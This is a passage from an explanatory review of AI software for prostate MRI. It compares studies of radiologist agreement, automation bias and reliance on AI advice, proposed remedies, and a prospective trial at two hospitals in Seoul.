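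Agreement between radiologists rose clearly in an earlier experiment with a Siemens prototype. In *A Novel Deep Learning Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System Improves the Accuracy* (2021), Winkel, Tong and colleagues had seven radiologists read 100 scans from a public dataset. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI help to improve radiologist accuracy in prostate MRI?* (2021), four radiologists read the first 50 scans with the software and the other 50 without it, while the other three did the opposite. After at least two weeks, all seven read the 100 scans again with the conditions swapped. Kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36 at a PI-RADS threshold of 4 and from 0.33 to 0.41 at a threshold of 3.

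*AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis using biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1* measured agreement between its two novices, who had each read only 20 to 50 prostate scans before the experiment. With AI, their kappa rose from 0.582 to 0.700 at a threshold of 3 and from 0.654 to 0.741 at a threshold of 4. The scans came from 646 men, the largest set in any of these comparisons, but the result comes from only one pair of readers.

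*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* also reports better agreement among less experienced readers. Nine radiologists and urologists scored 250 scans with and without ProAI, six weeks apart. Agreement rose significantly overall, but not among the senior radiologists (p = 0.91).

Other experiments found little change. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* (Russo, Bottazzi and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among the five readers who missed about three more cancers each with software than without it. They scored the scans without the software, then again 45 days later with the output of Lucida Medical's Pi on display. Kappa at a threshold of 3 went from 0.58 to 0.61, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

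Two experiments at Sapienza University in Rome tested Quantib Prostate, which colours the areas it rates as suspicious. Cipollari, Pecoraro and colleagues (2022), in *Biparametric prostate MRI*, compared an experienced reader with one who had three months' experience. With Quantib, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for lesion scores and from 0.42 to 0.44 for whether each man's scan was positive. These small differences are hard to interpret because the paper describes its design inconsistently. According to the text, both readers scored all 170 scans three times, once without help, once with measurements of diffusion and once with Quantib. But the table of patients lists three separate groups of 56 or 57 men, one for each method. If each method had its own group, differences between the patients alone could explain the changes in kappa.

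Forookhi, Laschena and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the experience gap in prostate multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging*, had four novices and an expert read scans from 200 men. They report a kappa for each novice, apparently for agreement with the expert. With the software, kappa rose for two novices (from 0.673 to 0.736 and from 0.586 to 0.613) and fell for the other two (from 0.628 to 0.483 and from 0.603 to 0.292), so the average fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The researchers concluded that the software could potentially improve agreement among inexperienced readers, although kappa rose for only two of the four.

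Some experiments collected the readings needed to measure agreement but measured only accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer*, readers scored the same scans with and without software, at least four weeks apart, but the paper gives no kappa. The software flagged 54 of the 70 men without significant cancer. The readers flagged just under half of the 70 with its help, almost the same as without it, so they did not accept all its marks.

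The table lists the experiments, with kappas given per patient unless noted otherwise. Their levels are not directly comparable, because some measure agreement across the full range of PI-RADS scores and others at a single threshold.

| Experiment | Readers, scans | Software | Order of reading and wash-out | Kappa without and with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelikman and colleagues | 6, 180 | National Cancer Institute | Alternating sessions | 0.507 to 0.704 (lesions: 0.336 to 0.748) |
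| Winkel and colleagues | 7, 100 | Siemens prototype | Both orders, at least 2 weeks apart | 0.22 to 0.36 (threshold 4) |
| *AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis using biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1* | 4, 646 | uAI (United Imaging) | Both orders, 4 weeks apart | 0.582 to 0.700 (2 novices, threshold 3) |
| *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* | 9, 250 | ProAI | Separate sessions, 6 weeks apart | Significant rise, except among senior radiologists |
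| Russo and colleagues | 5, 127 | Pi (Lucida Medical) | Unassisted first, 45 days apart | 0.58 to 0.61 (threshold 3) |
| Cipollari and colleagues | 2, 170 | Quantib | Unassisted first, at least 3 weeks apart | 0.42 to 0.44 (threshold 3) |
| Forookhi and colleagues | 4, 200 | Quantib | With and without, in batches of 50 | Rose for 2 readers, fell for 2 |
| *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* | 6, 100 | Siemens | Own score first, output straight afterwards | 0.584 to 0.573 |
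| Four-reader experiment (2023) | 4, 153 | Siemens | Own score first, output straight afterwards | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* | 3, 105 | FUSE-AI | Separate sessions, at least 4 weeks apart | None reported |

### Explanations that the data mostly rule out

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different measures of agreement. The rise from 0.336 to 0.748 reported by Gelikman and colleagues is for lesion scores, whereas the Naples researchers calculated kappa from one score per man. Software can help more with lesion scores, because a shared outline can also settle whether there is anything to mark. But kappa for patients rose by about 0.20 in one experiment and fell by 0.01 in the other, so the choice of measure explains only some of the difference.

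The version of PI-RADS does not explain why agreement rose in some experiments but not others. Winkel and colleagues and the four-reader experiment both used version 2, but agreement rose only in the first. The Naples and uAI experiments both used version 2.1, and again agreement rose in only one of them.

Low starting agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in agreement. Agreement among the four readers who read scans from 153 men started at 0.39 and stayed there, while agreement between the two novices who used uAI rose from 0.582. The starting level could still affect the size of a rise, since readers who already agree on nearly every scan have little left to gain.

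Another possibility is that readers agree more when the software suggests a PI-RADS score, since they can adopt it directly. The Siemens programs suggest a score, but agreement rose with the prototype and not in the two later experiments. The example from the National Cancer Institute's program shows only an outline. An outline or a coloured map may sometimes be enough to change agreement, but Quantib's coloured map made little difference in Cipollari and colleagues' experiment.

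*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* suggests that its result differs from that of Winkel and colleagues partly because their experiment used a consensus of radiologists as the reference standard. The choice of reference standard affects measured accuracy but not the kappa between readers.

### Seeing the software before or after deciding

The order of reading fits the results better. In both experiments where readers scored the scans before seeing the AI's output, they changed very few scores and agreement stayed the same. Every experiment with a clear rise in agreement used separate sessions for reading with and without the software. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* says the readers in the experiment by Gelikman and colleagues saw the AI's findings first and then reviewed them, and suggests that this order might have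 produced a different result in Naples too.

A radiologist who has already scored a scan 3 has decided what the doubtful area means and may need a strong reason to change her mind. If she sees the AI's mark before scoring the scan, it can affect where she looks and how she interprets the area. Two radiologists who start from the same mark are then more likely to give the same score.

The best evidence that agreement depends on when readers see the program's output comes from the three Siemens experiments, because they used versions of the same program. Agreement rose when readers had the output during a separate reading, but not when they saw it after committing to a score. However, the experiments also differed in software version, patients and readers. In the experiment with 153 men, the program was less accurate than all four readers, which alone could explain why they ignored it.

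Reading with and without the software in separate sessions does not guarantee that agreement will rise much. The readers tested by Russo and colleagues first read the scans unassisted. They read them again 45 days later with the software's output displayed from the start, and agreed only slightly more. If anything, experiments in which readers always used the software last should have exaggerated its benefit, because the readers had already practised on the scans.

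The effect of the wash-out period is harder to assess. In both experiments where readers committed to a score first, they saw the AI output without delay, so the effect of committing first cannot be separated from the effect of remembering the score. It is also hard to compare how often scores changed, because readers may score the same scan differently on a second reading even without AI. Readers changed about 6% of their scores in Naples and 1% in the four-reader experiment, but Twilt and colleagues found that 33% of scores differed after a four-week wash-out.

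This inconsistency cannot explain a rise in agreement between readers, though. If readers changed their scores at random between two unassisted sessions, they would agree about equally often in each. A long wash-out period makes individual scores more variable, but it does not make readers agree more often.

The ProAI experiment partly tests whether readers must see the software's output before forming an opinion for agreement to improve. In *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, readers rated their confidence in each case before deciding whether to open the software's results. They opened them in about 91% of readings, most often when they were unsure. Agreement rose even though they had already looked at the scan. However, rating confidence may commit readers less than recording a PI-RADS score, so recording a score first could still make them reluctant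 to change it.

Where the readers worked may also matter. All six readers in Naples worked at one specialist centre, where they may already have had similar scoring habits. The readers tested by Gelikman and colleagues took part in an international study, and Hall reports that they all worked at large academic hospitals. AI could reduce disagreement more between hospitals than within one, but none of these experiments compared the two.

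To separate the explanations, researchers would need to use the same software, scans and readers, and randomise whether each reader sees the output before or after scoring a scan. Each reader would score some scans each way, with an unassisted session weeks apart for comparison. This would show whether scoring first preserves disagreement, and whether it also preserves correct answers that readers would otherwise abandon.

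### Whether readers agreed on the right answer

A rise in agreement is useful to patients if readers increasingly settle on the right answer. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan is positive, the relation between accuracy and agreement is exact. Suppose one reader is wrong about a share e₁ of the men and another about a share e₂, and both are wrong about a share b. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

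D = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

If two readers each misread the scans of 25 men in 100 and disagree on 20, both are wrong on 15 and both are right on 65. If software reduces their disagreements to 12 but each reader still misreads 25, both are wrong on 19 and both are right on 69. Of the eight disagreements removed, four became shared correct answers and four became shared mistakes, no better than tossing a coin. The same even split occurs whenever agreement rises while the readers' error rates stay the same.

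Something like this may have happened to the patient scores in the experiment by Gelikman and colleagues, since agreement rose and the AUC did not, though the AUC doesn't give the exact number of errors the readers made at a threshold of 3 or 4. The lesion results are more mixed, because with the software the readers made fewer false marks but missed slightly more cancers. Counting both kinds of error, they made about 75 per 100 significant cancers without the software and 69 with it, a much smaller improvement than the one in agreement.

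Two other experiments report enough figures to estimate roughly how many mistakes readers share. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives D = (1 − κ) × (1 − Pe), where D is the share of scans on which two readers disagree and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Pe depends on the share of scans that readers call positive, which can be calculated from their sensitivity and specificity and the cancer rate. The table shows the results per 100 men, rounded to whole men, for an average pair of readers at a threshold of 3.

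| | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues, without software | 62 | 18 | 20 |
| Russo and colleagues, with software | 65 | 16 | 19 |
| Two novices, without uAI | 48 | 33 | 20 |
| Two novices, with uAI | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The calculation for the novices counts cancers of any grade and assumes that their sensitivity and specificity describe whole patients and that both novices called about the same share of scans positive. On these assumptions, the novices made far fewer shared mistakes with uAI and agreed more because they were more often right. Their AUC also rose, from 0.684 to 0.744. *AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis using biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1* reports that readers seldom gave up a correct judgement to follow a wrong output. Even with the software, both novices misjudged a quarter of the men.

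The small differences Russo and colleagues found could be due to chance, but their figures for individual readers show that kappa can stay almost unchanged while agreement shifts in opposite directions for two groups of men. Without software, the share of healthy men whom a reader cleared ranged from 49% to 74%. With it, the range narrowed to between 58% and 73%, mainly because the less experienced readers flagged fewer men. The share of significant cancers a reader found varied more with software, ranging from 74% to 96%, compared with 81% to 98% without it. The readers' thresholds for flagging healthy men seem to have become more similar, while the chance of catching a cancer depended more on who read the scan.

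The study by Winkel and colleagues cannot show whether readers converged on the correct answers. The readers' AUC rose, but it was measured against the consensus of three experienced radiologists. The rise therefore shows that readers' scores moved closer to that consensus, and is only weak evidence that they matched biopsy results better. The program was also trained on lesions that radiologists had marked, so it and the three experts may have missed the same cancers.

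With ProAI, accuracy improved most for the readers whose agreement also improved. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for the general radiologists and from 0.74 to 0.84 for the urologists. It barely changed for the senior radiologists (0.89 to 0.90), whose agreement did not improve. The comparison is unconvincing, however, because the two conditions used different scoring rules. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* states that a lesion suggested by the software made a patient positive only if the reader accepted it and it matched the reference standard. Taken literally, this means that a reader who accepted a false mark from ProAI would not have recorded a false alarm, whereas the same mistake without the software would have counted. Leaving out some of the assisted readers' mistakes would make them look more accurate and could make them seem to agree more.

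## Experiments on when radiologists follow or overrule the software

Radiologists tend to read prostate scans more accurately with software than without it, but often less accurately than the software alone. Twilt and colleagues found this with 61 readers, who could have matched the software by copying its scores and beaten it by also correcting some of its mistakes.

The same shortfall is common outside radiology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people made decisions with AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did worst when the AI was better and usually helped when the people were better.

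### The arithmetic of accepting advice

Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and a program reads 88 correctly. The program is right about 14 of the 20 scans she misread, and wrong about 6 of the 80 she read correctly. They therefore disagree about 20 scans, and what she does with those 20 determines her final score. If she accepts a share p of the good advice and a share q of the bad advice, the number of scans she gets right is

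80 + 14p − 6q

| Her response to the program | Good advice accepted, of 14 | Bad advice accepted, of 6 | Scans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts half of both | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Accepts everything | 14 | 6 | 88 |
| Accepts 90% of the good and 30% of the bad | 12.6 | 1.8 | about 91 |
| Always knows which is right | 14 | 0 | 94 |

If she accepts good and bad advice at the same rate, she gets at most 88 right, whatever that rate is. To do better, she has to tell good advice from bad. She also has to accept enough of the good advice, because if she accepts only half of it, she gets at most 87 right, even if she rejects all the bad advice. Researchers call rejecting good advice under-reliance and accepting bad advice over-reliance, or automation bias when the advice comes from a machine.

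Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make this argument more generally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They show that a team can do better than either member alone only if one can recognise and correct the other's mistakes. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which clinicians working with a much more accurate program stopped correcting it.

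### Eight radiologists, tested twice

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, measured both kinds of mistake on prostate MRI. They recruited eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy, five of whom rated their own experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert. The researchers trained a standard network on 1,211 public scans from PI-CAI. For each new scan, it gave a yes-or-no answer and an outline of any suspected cancer, but no measure of confidence.

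In the first experiment, each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of them from men with significant cancer. For each scan, they recorded their own answer, saw the software's, and then kept or changed theirs. Biopsy or surgery had established the true result for every man.

The second experiment took place at least 30 days later. Each radiologist first saw a page comparing the software's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with her own in the first experiment, both before and after she saw the software's answers. She had to answer a question about these figures before she could continue. She then read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first experiment, with the software's answer shown from the start.

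| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second experiment, 100 scans | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 shared scans, first experiment | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| 50 shared scans, second experiment | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The table shows the share of scans read correctly. The software got only 52 of the first 75 scans right, so the radiologists had some reason to doubt it.

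### What they did when they disagreed

In the first experiment, the eight radiologists gave 600 initial answers, 181 of which disagreed with the software. The paper's appendix reports what happened after those disagreements.

| | Switched to the software's answer | Kept her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software was right | 29 | 80 |
| Radiologist was right | 8 | 64 |

The radiologists accepted 27% of the good advice and 11% of the bad. They left 80 mistakes uncorrected by rejecting good advice, and made eight new ones by accepting bad advice. Accepting all the advice would have helped them little, because it would have corrected those 80 mistakes but also replaced 64 correct answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 16 correct answers in 600 readings.

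The radiologists lost more accuracy by failing to tell good advice from bad. A radiologist who always knew which of the two answers was right would have read 81% of the scans correctly. These radiologists had some ability to choose, since 78% of their switches were correct, compared with about 60% if they had switched at random.

They were also better at dismissing the software's marks than at finding cancers it had missed. When a radiologist first saw no cancer and the software marked one, she was right in 53 of 80 readings. When she reported cancer in a man whom the software had cleared, she was right in only 19 of 101. This is partly because most of the men had no significant cancer, so "no cancer" was more likely to be right. Even so, a radiologist who knew these figures might hesitate to report cancer in a man whom this program had cleared.

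Chen's (2025) dissertation, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, worked out the best way to combine the radiologist's and the software's answers on the 50 shared scans. If a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally, the best rule was usually to call a man positive only when both the radiologist and the software did. The counts from the first experiment show how this rule and its opposite would have performed on all 75 scans.

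| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 78.3% | 56.5% | 63.2% |
| Software alone | 82.6% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Radiologist with software | 80.4% | 59.9% | 66.2% |
| Positive only if both say so | 67.9% | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Positive if either says so | 92.9% | 43.8% | 58.8% |

Requiring both the radiologist and the software to flag a cancer would have been more accurate overall than either alone, but it would have missed about a third of the significant cancers, which few urologists would accept. Whether a team outperforms the software can therefore depend on how researchers weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy.

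### Why feedback did not help

Seeing the software's answer first, after feedback on its accuracy, made the radiologists slightly more likely to follow it. Their final answers matched the software's in 78.4% of readings, up from 75.5%. When they followed it, they were right in 79.1% of readings according to the paper's counts, although its text gives 87.3%. They overruled it in the other 173 of the 800 readings and were right in only 61 of those. On the 50 shared scans, they were no more accurate than in the first experiment.

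Chen measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a radiologist ended up with the software's answer. On the shared scans, reliance ranged from 6% to 75% in the first experiment and from 36% to 57% in the second. She compared these figures with each radiologist's ideal rate, which depended on how often the radiologist or the software was right when they disagreed. Six of the eight radiologists moved closer to their ideal rate, but the group's accuracy did not improve. A radiologist can follow the software at the ideal rate and still be no more accurate if they often follow it when it is wrong.

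Some of the apparent change in reliance on the software may be ordinary inconsistency between readings. The radiologists gave no answers of their own in the second experiment, so Chen had to compare their final answers with those they had given at least a month earlier.

The feedback also gave the radiologists little reason to defer to the software. On average, they had read 47 of 75 scans correctly on their own, and the software had read 52. They reported that the software often made mistakes in the transition zone, and their average trust in it fell from 3 out of 5 after the first experiment to 2.5 after the second. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the earlier display together, so they could not tell what effect either would have had alone.

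The radiologists did become slightly more confident in their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 experiment with trainees reading mammograms, those who changed only their confidence usually said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. So a rise in confidence is poor evidence that someone has looked at the images again.

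### Combining the radiologists by majority vote

Chen and colleagues also took a majority vote of the eight radiologists on each scan, using their stated confidence to break ties. In the first experiment, the vote without software was correct on 51 of the 75 scans. The vote of their final answers, after they had seen the software's, was correct on 55, compared with 52 for the software alone. That second vote found 20 of the 23 cancers, and the software found 19.

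Like the averaging in PI-CAI's combined system, voting helps when the voters make different mistakes. But a three-scan margin is small. The researchers got a p-value of 0.046 by repeatedly drawing samples of 400 from results on 75 scans. Drawing samples larger than the original data set makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. Even if the vote had corrected three of the software's mistakes and added none, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

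The advantage disappeared in the second experiment, where the vote was correct on 75 scans and the software on 76. Perhaps seeing the software's answer first led the radiologists to share more of its mistakes, so that a vote corrected fewer of them. In any case, no hospital could have eight radiologists read every prostate scan.

Individual readers have sometimes outperformed the software without combining their answers in a vote, as Xing and colleagues found when they scored readers lesion by lesion. *Explainable Anatomy-Guided AI for Prostate MRI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 72% for clinicians alone, 75% for the software and 77% for clinicians using it. Readers therefore often, but not always, rely too little on the software.

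### When radiologists follow wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving radiologists wrong suggestions. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the breast-imaging equivalent of PI-RADS. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

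*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, breaks down the results by radiologists' experience. The least experienced scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above what radiologists would have achieved unaided, so wrong suggestions may have lowered it by less than the difference between the two figures.

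*Automation bias in action*, published by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in July 2026, describes an experiment that tracked where ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme looked. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the program missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They rested their eyes on fewer points per second in these scans, and for less time on each, but both differences were small, so looking less carefully may explain only part of the fall.

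The same readers got better at rejecting false alarms. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women's scans that the program had wrongly marked. A false mark is easier to catch than a missed cancer because it shows the reader where to check. Correct marks can also improve the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI found breast cancer more accurately while spending more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast.

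False alarms can still mislead beginners. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, half of which had a false mark from the software. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 either way. The software also raised the beginners' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they thought was wrong, for fear of legal trouble.

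None of these experiments used prostate scans. For prostate MRI, the evidence comes from mistakes that real programs happened to make, and over-reliance looks less severe. In 19 readings in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, radiologists reported a cancer that the software had missed, and they gave up the right answer in only three of them. *AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis using biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1* also found that readers seldom abandoned correct judgements. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, however, a third of the suspicious scores that readers lowered belonged to men with significant cancer. The readers in two of these three prostate experiments answered before seeing the software's output. They might have missed more cancers if they had seen its "clear" result first, as the breast screening readers did.

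The software may also influence radiologists without changing their scores. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainees read breast scans alongside wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they scored correctly, they changed their recommendation to fit the wrong estimate. A prostate radiologist could likewise give the same PI-RADS score but change her advice about a biopsy. The experiments on prostate MRI recorded scores and diagnoses, so they would not have detected this.

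### How reliance changes with use

Most of these experiments lasted a few sessions, but radiologists may come to trust a program gradually. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

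The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study cannot show which, because nobody had established the true diagnosis for every scan. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not, a radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. Some of the first diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved real clots.

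Growing reliance on the software would be more worrying if radiologists also became worse at reading without it. None of these experiments measured whether they did. To find out, researchers would need to test the same radiologists without the software before and after months of routine use, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it.

### Four proposed remedies

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, when the software's answer differed from theirs, radiologists who had committed to an answer first kept 64 of 72 correct answers, but also 80 of 109 wrong ones. Committing first also added about 20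 seconds per scan. It is therefore most useful when the radiologist is more accurate than the software.

Having radiologists score a scan before they see the AI's score does not always protect correct answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's scores by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong score in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and in 33.9% when they had already given their own. They may have accepted the wrong scores because a shift of one category seemed plausible.

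A second remedy is to show how certain the software is. The certainty has to be calibrated, meaning that cancer should be present in about 70% of the scans to which the software gives a 70% chance of cancer. In the earlier example, the program was right about 14 of the 20 scans on which it and the radiologist disagreed. Suppose its certainty was high for 12 of these, of which it got 11 right, and low for the other eight, of which it got three right. If she accepted only the high-certainty advice, she would correct 11 of her mistakes and make one new one. She would then get 80 + 11 − 1 = 90 scans right, two more than the program.

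There is little direct evidence that radiologists use certainty this well. The radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study asked for a probability of cancer but did not have one. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* shows that high and low scores can identify scans on which the software is usually right, but in that study a fixed rule acted on the scores, not a radiologist. Radiologists may also weigh the advice badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own. Predictions made from the same image are not independent.

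Explanations are a third option, but results so far conflict. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, adding a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the AI cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong scores to 17.8% when they saw the AI first and 17.2% when they saw it second. However, each radiologist used the heat maps last, after an unaided session and a session with ordinary AI, so practice could account for some of the improvement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites studies outside radiology in which explanations made people reject more bad advice but also more good advice. The same effect could worsen under-reliance on prostate software, which radiologists already tend to rely on too little. The outlines shown to radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study did not prevent under-reliance.

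The last remedy is to train radiologists on the software's typical mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that teams do better when they learn the strengths and weaknesses of both partners. Chen and colleagues gave only overall scores as feedback, which were too general to test this. A radiologist might learn more from hearing, for example, that the software was usually right when it cleared a man she had flagged but often wrong when it flagged a man she had cleared. Pesapane suggests recording every disagreement. A department could then collect such figures for its own patients, provided that someone later added the biopsy results.

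Training that shows only the software's successes can also do harm. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues with five correct marks, to build trust. A hospital that introduces software with a few impressive examples could accidentally have the same effect.

### How much to leave to the software

Anwar Padhani and Nickolas Papanikolaou argue in *European Radiology* (2025) that the safeguards should depend on how much the software decides. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What does it take to implement AI into prostate MRI workflow?*, they favour using it to support a radiologist's decision, as a second reader, or to point out areas that need another look. They would let it triage patients, or decide the scans on which it is most confident, only with carefully set thresholds and close supervision. They advise against letting it work alone, which they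 say would require "near-perfect accuracy", but accept that this might be useful where there are very few radiologists.

Padhani and Papanikolaou oppose letting the software decide alone, partly because radiologists can catch its mistakes. But when radiologists overruled the software in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, they corrected 61 of its mistakes and introduced 112 of their own. Removing the radiologists still wouldn't be safe, because this software missed four of the 32 significant cancers and falsely flagged 20 of the 68 other men. Padhani and Papanikolaou also object that it would be unclear who was accountable if the software decided alone. Better accuracy would not resolve that objection, since someone would still need to take responsibility when a rare mistake harmed a patient.

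## Prospective studies, trials and regulatory clearance

Most studies of prostate MRI software use stored scans from men whose biopsy decisions have already been made, so the new readings cannot affect their care. In a prospective study, researchers write the plan first and enrol men as they come to the hospital, so the readings can determine who has a biopsy and where the needle goes.

This matters most for spots that only the software marks. In a study of stored scans, a correct mark may count as a false alarm because nobody biopsied the spot. In a prospective study, the urologist can biopsy it. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, which tested Lucida Medical's Pi on stored scans, calls for studies with separate biopsies of the lesions the software marks.

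Enrolling every eligible man also stops researchers from picking scans that suit the software. Radiologists in a prospective study work as they normally do, with the patient's history, colleagues to ask and a queue of other scans, so the study is a better test of time savings. Sun and colleagues found that software saved nearly four minutes per scan, but a busy department might save less if radiologists have to wait for the results or correct the draft report.

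### Two hospitals in Seoul

*MRI-based Deep Learning Algorithm for Assisting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Detection* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few prospective tests. Between December 2022 and July 2023, two hospitals in Seoul enrolled 205 men who were due to have a biopsy. The study compared a commercial program, working alone from the biparametric images, with the radiologists' clinical reports, which drew on all the images. It therefore did not test assisted reading. The authors' affiliations include Siemens and Siemens Healthineers.

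Urologists took targeted cores from every lesion that either the radiologists or the software scored 3 or higher. They sampled 259 lesions, of which 117 were significant cancers.

| | Lesions marked | Significant cancers among them | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 227 | 109 | 93% | 48% |
| Software | 163 | 94 | 80% | 58% |

The software raised fewer false alarms but missed 23 cancers, compared with eight for the radiologists. These totals also show what happened when the two disagreed. If at least one of them marked each of the 259 lesions, as the design implies, the lesions divide as follows:

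| Marked by | Lesions | Significant cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 131 | 86 (66%) |
| Radiologists only | 96 | 23 (24%) |
| Software only | 32 | 8 (25%) |

About a quarter of the spots marked only by the radiologist were cancer, as were about a quarter of those marked only by the software. A radiologist who dismissed every spot that only the software marked would have missed eight cancers, and one who dismissed every spot that only she marked would have missed 23.

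The eight extra cancers probably changed few decisions about whether to do a biopsy. The radiologists had flagged 96 of the 97 men with significant cancer, so nearly all the cancers they missed were in men they had flagged for another lesion. Carey's *DL algorithm targeting prostate cancer demonstrates clinical impact* shows one such man, aged 65. The radiologist and the software both marked a cancer at the back of his prostate, but only the software marked a second one at the front. Finding the second tumour could still affect where doctors aim the needle or how they plan treatment.

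The software had an AUC of 0.53 for lesions under half a cubic centimetre, barely better than chance, while the radiologists had 0.69. But Xing and colleagues found that software helped readers most with small lesions, so this benefit may depend on the program or on how researchers choose the scans.

The study was prospective, but all its patients were having a biopsy, as in the Freiburg study, so they were not typical of men who have a prostate MRI. This helps explain why the radiologists' specificity was only 21%. Targeted cores would not reliably find a cancer that both the radiologists and the software had missed, so the sensitivities reported for both are probably too high.

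### Using software only for a score of 3

Lee and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had adjusted only the radiologists' scores of 3. All the men had biopsies anyway, so the study did not test this way of working in practice.

| | Men with significant cancer flagged, of 97 | Other men cleared, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 96 | 23 |
| Software alone | 85 | 70 |
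| Radiologists, with software adjusting scores of 3 | 93 | 48 |

Consulting the software about scores of 3 would have spared 25 men a needless biopsy but missed three more cancers. Specificity would have risen from 21% to 44%, and sensitivity would have fallen from 99% to 96%. Lee and colleagues describe sensitivity as similar, but with only 97 cancers, the true loss of sensitivity could be from under 1 to about 9 percentage points.

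PSA density offers a similar trade-off at almost no cost. Among the 1,476 men with a score of 3, a density cut-off of 0.15 would have avoided about eight needless biopsies for each cancer missed. The software's ratio in Seoul was 25 to 3, also about eight. The Seoul ratio is very imprecise because it depends on three cancers, and the two groups of men differ. Still, a hospital that already uses PSA density needs to know what the software adds to it, which can't be learned from a comparison with the radiologists' scores alone.

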